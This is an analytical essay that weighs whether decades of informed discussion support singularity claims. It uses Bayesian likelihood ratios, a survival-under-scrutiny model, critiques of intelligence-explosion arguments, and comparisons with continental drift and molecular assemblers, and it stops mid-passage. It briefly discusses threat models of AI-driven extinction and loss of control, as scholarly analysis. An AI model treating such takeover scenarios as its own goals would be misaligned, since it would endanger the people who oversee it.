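# How much weight decades of informed discussion should carry in judging claims about a technological singularity

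## The singularity claims and the argument from long discussion

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and transforms the world in ways we cannot reliably predict. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity. Proponents think a given singularity claim is likely, and most expect the event within decades. Sceptics think it is unlikely or unfounded, and some regard it as a religious belief expressed in technical terms.

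One argument for the singularity is that informed people have discussed the idea for two decades or more without dismissing it, so it probably has some merit. Someone who knows little about computers or minds can still use this argument, because it relies on how other people have behaved. Its strength depends first on what those people were discussing, and they were discussing several different things.

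### Three claims under one name

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Singularity Institute, sorted singularity claims into three schools. LessWrong, an online forum he started, lists them as accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his version of the singularity on accelerating change. He observes that information technology improves exponentially while people expect progress to continue at its present pace, and he extends the curves to predict dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Strictly speaking, an exponential curve contains no singularity, because it grows without limit but does not reach infinity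 at any finite date. In the comments under his essay *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested how one could still arise. If history is a series of exponential explosions, and the time each one takes is itself shrinking exponentially, then one might expect a literal singularity. Aaronson accepted the word on those terms but objected to the optimism.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that "our models must be discarded" once minds greater than human ones drive events. The underlying idea is that predicting an agent takes at least as much intelligence as the agent has. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not describe. He listed four routes to such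 minds, not all of which strictly need AI: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would therefore design better machines than humans can. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers recast this as an argument with three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that, if there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will soon follow. The third is that, if that happens,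 there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three premises assume that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which is easier to put into numbers. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are human-level AIs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point speed would in theory be infinite. Chalmers says that physics rules out infinite speed, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere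 near the physical limits.

One of these versions could be true while another is false. Kurzweil extends his curve past the arrival of superhuman machines, which Vinge says nobody can do. Good's feedback loop might die out even if technology in general kept accelerating. People who agree that "the singularity" is worth taking seriously may therefore have different propositions in mind. Vinge (1998) noticed this problem himself, remarking in a message that discussions of his idea had mostly "spread out to things quite different". He then restated the idea, saying that superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues, and that the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is much milder than the image of an opaque wall. A claim that is weakened during discussion may well survive, but only in its weaker form.

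### Sixty years of discussion

The idea is older than Vinge's use of the word. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, although Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Good's article followed in 1965 and, by Chalmers's account, went largely unappreciated. Vinge introduced the term in a 1983 opinion piece and developed it in the 1993 essay, which he wrote for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored.

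In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a critical debate on the singularity. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that the idea had been the topic of thousands of conversations, but that these rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks that September anyone could join an open debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. The commentators ranged from Yudkowsky, who was certain of a singularity, to the philosopher Max More, who expected a "surge" instead. In a message partway through the debate, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and answered, Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so no single view got enough criticism to make progress.

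Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea to a much larger audience. In 2008–09 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, convened a panel of researchers on the long-term future of AI. In its interim report of August 2009, the panel expressed overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It suggested that researchers explain to the public why radical outcomes were unlikely. It also wanted more work on methods for understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, to reduce surprises.

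Chalmers's paper appeared the next year. He wrote that the discussion since Good had mostly taken place outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops, and he wanted philosophers and scientists to join it. They did. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran 26 commentaries, with nine philosophers and eight AI researchers among the contributors. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, sorted them roughly as follows:

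| Attitude to a singularity | Commentaries |
|---|---|
| Endorse the claim that it is likely | about 4 |
| Lean that way, or discuss it sympathetically | about 11 |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 |
| Wholeheartedly sceptical | about 7 |

Chalmers judged that four of the seven firm sceptics never really engaged with his arguments. He was assessing his own critics, so the figure deserves some caution. The academics who had agreed to write about the subject were clearly divided, with more of them sympathetic than opposed.

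Springer then published *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a volume edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues that included critical replies to its chapters. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and discussion shifted towards the dangers. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a later sceptical paper describes how Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the idea of an intelligence explosion to argue that AI could cause human extinction.

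In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both said that the singularity had arrived. Altman described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's version than to Good's. Someone could accept everything Altman said and still doubt that machines will improve themselves in an accelerating loop.

### The argument in numbered premises

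The argument from long discussion has no standard text, but similar arguments exist. During the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky defended the strong form of the singularity by pointing to informed people who shared his view, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. He could not think offhand of a major technologist who had heard of the strong form and preferred a softer one. Hanson (1998) asked in reply whether they all meant the same thing by it and why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent analysis that had passed editorial review.

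The science journalist John Horgan found a similar inference in a *New York Times* article on Kurzweil, that the singularity deserves to be taken seriously because smart, accomplished people believe in it. Horgan rejected this inference in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* (2010). He wrote that he also knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

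Both of these inferences count believers. The argument from long discussion adds time and exposure to criticism, and that brings it nearer to what Aaronson called the "argument from absence of counterarguments". Written out, it goes:

1. Informed people have considered the singularity claims for a long time.
2. If the claims were a bad idea, these people would probably have exposed it by now.
3. They have not exposed it.
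4. So the claims have some merit.

The premises make the conclusion only probable, which is no defect, since most everyday reasoning works that way. "Two decades" fits the period from Vinge's 1993 essay to the early 2010s well. The discussion has now run for more than three decades since that essay, and for six since Good. But these totals make premise 1 look stronger than it is. If Hanson and Chalmers are right about the early years, much of that time was spent on conversation among enthusiasts, and outsiders have offered sustained criticism for a much shorter part of it.

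The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Horgan's comparison also counts against this premise, since theologians have discussed resurrection for far longer than anyone has discussed the singularity, and they have not produced a test that would expose a mistake. Aaronson worried more specifically that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover, while pursuing it, a wholly unexpected reason why it was the wrong goal. Today's critics cannot give that reason, so their failure to give it means less for longer-range forecasts. On premise 3, sceptics have published many objections, and how well the claims have withstood them is a separate question.

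### Four things "some merit" might mean

The phrase in the conclusion is vague enough to cover four claims of very different strength: that the singularity deserves study, that it is possible, that it is likely, and that it will happen by a given date.

Chalmers argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would be reason for at least a hundred people to think hard about it. This case for study rests mostly on the size of the stakes and very little on how long people have discussed the idea. Sceptics can also accept that the idea deserves study. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk against Bostrom's scenario, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski conceded at the outset that so many people took the scenario seriously that he had to take them seriously.

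To say that a singularity is possible is to make a claim about the world, though a weak one. Haggstrom (2013), in *No nonsense*, defended the intelligence explosion against a colleague who had called it nonsense, but said explicitly that he was not arguing that it was likely. Aaronson separated possibility from likelihood more sharply. He thought a singularity was compatible with all known laws of physics, but guessed in 2008 that human-level AI would take many centuries or even millennia.

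The distance from "possible" to "likely" can be enormous, as a calculation by the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), illustrates. He split Vinge's claim into three steps: human-level AI within a century (A), rapid self-improvement (B) and a transformed world (C). Since C requires B and B requires A,

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B).

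Nielsen held that nobody understood brains or computers well enough to put either of the first two probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9, and he put the third between 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2%, and multiplying the high ends gives about 73%. With the tighter ranges he thought moderate, the result runs from roughly 1% to 50%. He concluded that the singularity is a serious possibility. Several readers objected that the answer depends on how many steps the claim is divided into, and Nielsen replied that finer steps would need higher probabilities to stay consistent with the whole. Even if he is right, "serious possibility" here covers anything from about a 1% chance to a 50% chance.

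Giving a date is a further claim, because someone can think an event likely and have almost no idea when it will happen. In 2010 Chalmers gave human-level AI before 2100 a probability somewhat over one half, but he also said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Vinge, by contrast, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

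Probability theory gives a precise measure of how much a piece of evidence should change an opinion. Suppose a woman has just bought a house and wonders whether the roof is sound. Before any rain, she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. This is her prior, the probability she gives the claim before considering the evidence. Then it pours all night, and in the morning the ceiling is dry.

A sound roof would certainly leave the ceiling dry. A leaky one might too, because water can run down inside a wall; say it would do so one time in four. The dry ceiling is then four times as probable if the roof is sound as if it leaks, and this four is the likelihood ratio. The rule for updating is simplest in odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it:

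posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Her prior odds were 1 to 1, so the dry ceiling raises them to 4 to 1, and her posterior, the probability after the evidence, is 80%. If a surveyor's report had left her with a prior of only 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the same dry ceiling would have raised her odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but her posteriors are far apart because her priors were different.

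Now suppose it had only drizzled. A leaky roof would leave the ceiling dry after nine drizzles out of ten, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1, and the same dry ceiling raises her confidence that the roof is sound only from 50% to about 53%.

The argument from long discussion treats the absence of a decisive refutation as evidence for a claim. The likelihood ratio for this evidence is the probability of that absence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Premise 2 amounts to saying that the discussion tested the claim severely, so a false claim would probably have been refuted. The ratio may differ among the four conclusions. Informed critics could find a contradiction in the idea, or a conflict with known physics, by reasoning alone, so their failure to find one is real evidence that a singularity is possible. But the debates of 1993 to 2013 would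 have gone much the same whether the singularity were due in 2045 or 2145. The likelihood ratio between those two dates is therefore close to 1, and the twenty years of discussion should barely change anyone's view on timing.

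## What surviving years of scrutiny shows

Premise 2 of the argument from long discussion is that informed people would probably have exposed a bad idea by now. That probability depends on how quickly critics refute false claims of this kind, and a simple model converts their speed into a likelihood ratio.

### The survival formula

Suppose critics refute false claims at a steady rate r per year and never refute a true one. To find the chance that a false claim survives T years, cut the period into n short intervals. The claim gets through each interval with probability 1 − rT/n, so it gets through all of them with probability (1 − rT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rT), where e is the constant 2.718. A true claim survives with probability 1. Dividing 1 by e^(−rT) gives

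likelihood ratio = e^(rT).

Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a prior of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then learns that the claim has survived twenty years of discussion. If r is 0.1, the ratio is e², or about 7.4, which raises her odds to 7.4 to 19 and gives a posterior of 28%. If r is 0.01, the ratio is only 1.2 and her posterior is 6%.

| r per year | Average life of a false claim | Chance that it survives 20 years | Likelihood ratio | A 5% prior becomes |
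|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 2% | 55 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 14% | 7.4 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 37% | 2.7 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 82% | 1.2 | 6% |

For twenty years of survival to bring a 5% prior up to even odds, r has to be about 0.15.

Scrutiny varies from year to year, but the formula still applies because only the sum of the yearly rates matters. Fifteen years of casual talk at 0.01 and five years of determined criticism at 0.1 add up to 0.65, which gives a ratio of 1.9 and a posterior of 9%. The formula also assumes that critics never refute a true claim, which can make survival look like stronger evidence than it is. If critics wrongly reject true claims at a rate q, the ratio drops to e^((r−q)T). If people abandon true and false ideas equally fast because of fashion, survival is no evidence at all.

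### What sets the rate of refutation

Nobody has measured r for singularity claims. The time other long disputes took to settle and the conditions under which the critics worked can help us estimate it.

For most of the period since Good's article, critics could not test the idea of an intelligence explosion by experiment, because that takes machines capable of doing AI research. They could do little more than look for contradictions and bad extrapolations. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) counts more recent experiments against the claim, under the heading "Sixty Years Without Empirical Validation". By its account, every experiment designed to test the hypothesis produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then a plateau. That is evidence against the view that self-improvement takes off easily. It is much weaker evidence against proponents who expect a take-off only above some threshold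 of capability, since they would predict a plateau from weaker systems anyway. AI systems have also advanced. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites cases in which AI helped to write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them.

A claim may also go unrefuted because able critics see no reason to examine it. Aaronson explained in *The Singularity Is Far* that he had not made the singularity his subject partly because there was little worth saying about it and others were already saying it well. Since smart people were working on it, he thought, everyone else had less need to. That is sensible for one computer scientist, but if most able sceptics reason this way, no refutation will appear whether or not the claim is true. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) observed in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that the idea had received more debate outside mainstream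 AI than within it, which he attributed partly to its association with life extension and transhumanism.

The dates of the published criticism suggest that serious effort came late. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys critiques of the intelligence explosion and of related warnings. Apart from the published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, the ten sceptical works it cites all date from 2015 or later. The survey overstates how late the criticism came, because it leaves out earlier critics such as the philosophers who answered Chalmers in 2012. Even so, much of this work began at about the time the argument's "two decades" ended.

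Finally, a person can rely on not having heard a refutation only if one would have reached them. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2011) named the everyday version of this reasoning in his title, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. A commuter assumes that a bridge is open because the local radio has not reported a closure. This is reasonable if the station covers the roads, would soon learn of a closure and has had time to report it, and if she has been listening. If any of these conditions fails, the lack of a report is weak evidence that the bridge is open. A columnist in the Illinois Times described a friend who flatly denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, on the grounds that he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had hardly covered it.

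Most people who have heard of the singularity know it from popular books and interviews with technologists. An objection to its growth assumptions in a philosophy journal is unlikely to reach them, and if it does, they will probably also see a reply and have no good way to judge between the two. For them, r may be close to zero even if specialists have already seriously weakened the claim.

### When nobody finds an alternative

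Philosophers of science have studied a similar argument. Physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism, the standard account of how particles get their mass, for decades before they could test it, largely because nobody had found another account that worked. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) asked whether failing to find an alternative can support a theory.

Let T be the statement that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Let F be the statement that scientists have looked for an alternative and not found one. F has no direct bearing on T, so the argument takes a detour through Y, the unknown number of alternatives that fit the existing data and predict something different. It also needs D, the difficulty of the problem relative to the scientists' abilities. The proof rests on five conditions:

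1. For anyone who already knew Y, learning F would make no difference to the probability of T.
2. D and Y are independent of each other.
3. More alternatives never make F more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
4. More alternatives never make T more probable.
5. There are at least two possible values of Y for which the smaller one makes both F and T strictly more probable.

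It follows that P(T given F) is greater than P(T). In the proof, P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) reduces to a sum over pairs of possible values of Y. Each term multiplies the difference in the probability of T between the two values by the difference in the probability of F. By conditions 3 and 4, these differences never have opposite signs, so no term is negative, and by condition 5 at least one term is positive. The result holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, provided she is not certain.

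The theorem shows that F supports the theory, but not how strongly. Dawid and colleagues point out that F also supports the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for current science, and may support that hypothesis more strongly.

The survival formula shows that a claim's survival can be stronger evidence that the question is hard than that the claim is true. Suppose someone thinks the singularity question is equally likely to be tractable, with r at 0.1, or very hard, with r at 0.01. Her prior for the claim is again 5%. After twenty years without a refutation, her probability for the claim has risen to 10%, while her probability that the question is very hard has risen from 50% to 82%.

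Dawid and colleagues suggest judging the size of the effect by the research programme's record. If similar theories in the same programme went on to predict correctly, those theories probably had few alternatives, and so perhaps this one has few too. The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that the argument matters only with implausibly tuned priors. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* uses the same idea to reply that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. Singularity theory has no comparable record of confirmed predictions. Dellsén's *Realism and the absence of rivals* argues that the support a theory gets from an absence of rivals depends heavily on social and historical factors, including how the scientific community is organised. Singularity theory has been debated mainly on internet forums, so it does poorly by this standard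 too. Some philosophers reject the whole approach. *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument: an empiricist note* argues that the proof cannot persuade anyone who does not already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence.

The no-alternatives argument has a more basic problem when applied to the intelligence explosion, because alternatives are already known. Self-improvement might run away, settle into steady exponential growth, or fizzle out after a few rounds. All three possibilities fit the existing data but lead to different futures, so anyone who wants to use the argument here would first have to rule out the other two.

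### Flaws that nobody can see yet

Aaronson worried that the decisive objection to a distant goal may still be undiscovered. He said this was one reason that, even in his own field, he had never taken the possibility of quantum computers for granted.

His point changes the formula. Let v be the probability that a false claim has a flaw that today's critics could find if they looked long enough. With probability 1 − v, the flaw will stay hidden until some future discovery. A false claim then survives with probability

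(1 − v) + v × e^(−rT).

As T grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only the first. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − v), however much scrutiny the claim survives. If v is 0.5, the limit is 2, which can raise a 5% prior to at most about 10%. If v is 0.9, the limit is 10, and the same prior can reach 34%. v is likely to be lower for claims about the more distant future.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments to *The Singularity Is Far* that the same ignorance undermines confident scepticism about dates, because nobody who didn't know how to build AI could know that it was far off. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight still looked fifty years away or impossible when it was five years away. He is right that unknown facts could make AI either nearer or further off than it looks. That is a reason for wide uncertainty, but it doesn't increase how much a claim's survival under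 scrutiny can show.

Critics can affect r, however, and Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to. *AI Timelines* (Karnofsky 2021) describes his attempt to find fatal flaws in the hypothesis that this may be the most important century in human history, because of AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He and his colleagues first talked to AI researchers and economists, but found that they could not state their own case precisely enough for anyone to refute it. So they wrote technical reports on its main parts and commissioned outside reviews. Machine-learning researchers reviewed a forecast based on the computing power of brains, and economists reviewed a report on explosive growth. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points, but Karnofsky judged that none of these points showed a report contradicting a clear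 expert consensus. He concluded that the hypothesis seemed to have survived, and he believed it more strongly than before.

This is much better evidence than twenty years of conversation. Karnofsky's team put the claims in writing, paid people to criticize them and published most of the results. If the exercise amounted to three years at an r of 0.2, it gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which is higher than the ratio for two decades at an r of 0.01. But there are reasons not to go much higher. The reviewers examined separate reports, and an argument that combines sound reports can still fail in how it connects them. It is also easy to avoid contradicting an expert consensus on a subject that, as Karnofsky says, has no field of experts devoted to it. He agreed that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, and conceded that people with devastating objections might find the subject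 too silly to engage with. His remedy was to make the hypothesis better known so that it would attract stronger critics. He was also testing a claim about powerful AI arriving this century, which could be true without runaway self-improvement.

### How the claims have fared

Premise 3 says that informed people have not exposed the singularity claims as a bad idea. Sceptics have certainly tried. Walsh set out six arguments against runaway growth, while predicting that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years anyway:

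- Speed is not intelligence. A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess.
- There is no reason why human intelligence in particular should be the tipping point.
- Being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it.
- Returns may diminish with each round of improvement.
- Intelligence may have limits, perhaps not far above the human level.
- Some problems are so complex that even exponentially growing computing power cannot solve them.

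The last two are weak as they stand. Walsh concedes that human intelligence may be nowhere near the limit, and that much of AI works by finding good approximate answers to problems that are intractable in the worst case. His third argument, which he rated among the strongest, is weaker now than when he made it. In 2016 he could say that deep learning had transformed speech recognition without improving deep learning itself, since people had made all the algorithmic improvements. The cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* show AI systems now contributing to that work.

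Diminishing returns are a more serious objection. Walsh points out that if each generation of machines adds only half as much as the last, intelligence never gets beyond double its starting value (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2). Chalmers's speed explosion uses the same kind of series, but the time per round halves instead of the gain, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Both sums are correct, so arithmetic cannot settle the dispute over which quantity shrinks.

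The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case on this ground in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans far behind. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four other reasons for doubt.

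Good ideas get harder to find. Engineers doubled the power of computer chips every two years or so from 1971 to 2014, in line with Moore's law, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold over the same period. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Physical limits rule out some routes. Performance also improves far more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, while skill at chess and Go rose only linearly as computing power rose exponentially.

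Thorstad then argues that the best-known defences do not overcome these doubts. Chalmers assumed that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. This comparison is a single observation from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Bostrom's model requires progress to get easier as machines improve. He inferred this from Moore's law by assuming that research effort had stayed roughly constant, when it had grown enormously.

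The replies show how much of this stands. When Riley Harris summarised the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that growth can accelerate towards infinity even with strongly diminishing returns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the algebra. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. A standard economic model gives

growth in A = constant × L^λ × A^(1−β),

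where λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows relative to A. If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, however, doubling their efficiency doubles the labour, so L is proportional to A and

growth in A = constant × A^(1+λ−β).

When λ is greater than β, the exponent exceeds 1 and the curve reaches a vertical asymptote at a finite date. Ideas still get harder to find, but each gain in efficiency adds research power faster than it uses up easy discoveries. Whether growth follows this path therefore depends on how strongly returns diminish. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the returns to software research may be high enough for this to happen, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

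The argument about bottlenecks also depends on measuring how far research labour can substitute for computing power. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), sceptics think the two are complements, because researchers must eventually test their ideas in experiments that need a lot of computing. In that case, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for the same machines. If better thinking can substitute for experiments, limited computing power would matter much less.

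Thorstad replied in the comments under Harris's summary that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He said they were one of five reasons for doubt, and that proponents needed a strong argument to outweigh them. Another commenter asked what evidence would satisfy him, short of an intelligence explosion happening. That is a fair question, and proponents who are waiting for a capability threshold face the opposite one, which is what evidence would convince them that no explosion is coming.

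Thorstad's critique weakens Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments more than it weakens the claim itself. He says that his reasons do not make a singularity physically impossible. He has also softened his thesis, calling the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of the working paper, Thorstad (2022), but "undersupported" in the published abstract. The claim that a singularity is possible has survived largely intact, but the claim that one is likely has lost two of its main supports and depends on quantities that economists are still trying to estimate.

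Some elementary points have surfaced only recently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* appeared 61 years after Good's article and argues that recent models neglected how long each round of the feedback loop takes. If every round takes at least some fixed time, say to train and test a new system, growth cannot reach a vertical asymptote, however large the gain per round. The models also describe increasing efficiency but leave out increasing intelligence. Since basic properties of the claim went neglected for so long, the scrutiny was probably not severe, and r was probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

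Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar view from inside the field. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), covers the case, made mainly by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that a sudden jump in machine capability could lead to catastrophe. Garfinkel knew of no piece longer than a page that used human evolution to argue for such a jump, although many people found the analogy persuasive. The interviewers noted that very few sceptical experts had written down point by point where they disagreed. Garfinkel had circulated some objections and received little pushback, while the arguments were influencing how millions of dollars were spent and what careers many people chose.

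He compared himself to someone who reads a published proof and finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. The theorem may still be true, and someone may repair the proof, but the reader can no longer treat the theorem as established. After going through the arguments carefully, he had cut his estimate of the risk of such accidents by roughly a factor of ten. If one careful reader could change his estimate that much, years of earlier discussion had left a great deal unexamined.

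### Survival by redefinition

Garfinkel also noticed that many people had moved away from the classic arguments but kept the conclusion. They relied on newer arguments, some of which rested on a couple of recent blog posts. In one case Hanson criticised such a post, its author replied, and the exchange petered out. Thorstad describes the same shift, noting that several recent writers argue for catastrophic risk from AI without assuming a singularity. He commends them for this, but adds that they have more to prove because they assume slower growth and less powerful machines.

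The word "singularity" has been even more flexible. Yudkowsky warned in the comments to *The Singularity Is Far* that the term "has mutated over time". Vinge's 1983 essay, quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), described a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. In June 2025 Altman announced, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." People went on making plans and forecasts much as before, so this was not the transition Vinge had described.

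The sixteen comments under Harris's summary include several definitions of "singularity". One commenter defined it as an economy that grows more than tenfold within a decade, and another contrasted AI that can do most useful work with AI that can overpower humanity. Thorstad insisted on separating a technological singularity from an economic one. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* answers the philosophers' criticism by calling the most extreme scenarios highly improbable and defending the weaker claim that self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

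Weakening a claim under criticism is often the right response and isn't dishonest, and the weaker version deserves a higher prior because less has to be true for it to hold. But if proponents revise the claim whenever an objection succeeds, its name will survive whether or not the original claim was true, so the name's survival has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for the claim. Only a proposition that stays fixed can gain support by surviving, and a revised one starts again at T = 0. At an r of 0.1, a version first stated two years ago has a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

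## What became of other ideas debated for decades

Informed people have also argued for decades about other large ideas, and the histories of those ideas give some idea of how quickly critics expose a false claim. Continental drift and the nuclear chain reaction turned out to be real. Molecular assemblers and fusion power are unfinished engineering projects. Parapsychology has failed most careful tests but still has defenders.

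### Five long arguments

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, especially in the United States, mainly because nobody knew of a force that could push a continent through the ocean floor. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews published a way to test it. If new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, its rock should record each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field as a stripe, and the stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. Survey ships found the mirrored stripes, and by the late 1960s most earth scientists accepted that continents move. In 1940 informed people had been discussing the idea for nearly thirty years and most of them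 thought they had shown it was false, so anyone who judged it then by its reception would have been wrong.

Physicists had speculated about releasing the energy in atoms since the early 1900s. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the prospect of power from atoms as "moonshine". Soon afterwards the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way to do it. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would sustain itself. He didn't know which element would work, and he spent five years on the wrong ones. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty that it no longer needed to maintain his secret patent. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, obtained the results that revealed nuclear fission in uranium. By the following spring teams in Paris and New York had detected the extra neutrons. A reactor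 ran in Chicago in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

K. Eric Drexler, then at MIT, described molecular assemblers in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). These devices would hold reactive molecules in the right position to bond, and so build products with atomic precision, including more assemblers. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* records that he expected them within 30 years. His best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters between the two men. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need fingers to control each atom, and that these would be too fat and too sticky for the job. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, any more than enzymes do. Smalley objected that enzymes work in water and cannot make silicon, steel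 or most of what modern technology needs. Drexler replied that his factories had no enzymes either, and that positioning the molecules precisely would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley ended by saying that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the one you wanted, and neither man proposed an experiment to settle the disagreement.

Three years later, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a committee report to Congress, found the feasibility of the systems Drexler proposed hard to evaluate, because nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. The arguments relied on accepted science, but nobody could reliably predict the systems' speed, error rate or efficiency. The committee put Drexler's work in the same tradition as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and modern studies of space elevators. Rockets have since reached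 space, but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee recommended funding experimental demonstrations.

Some of these now exist. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, pressed a molecule carrying two carbon atoms against a silicon surface to leave the pair there, working at four degrees above absolute zero. This succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts. They then built a pattern of eight carbon atoms, and the three further steps had success rates of 97%, 92% and 84%. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, came closer to testing Smalley's objection. On bare silicon, their first tool left its carbon behind in only 54% of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They redesigned the tool, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and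 the new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

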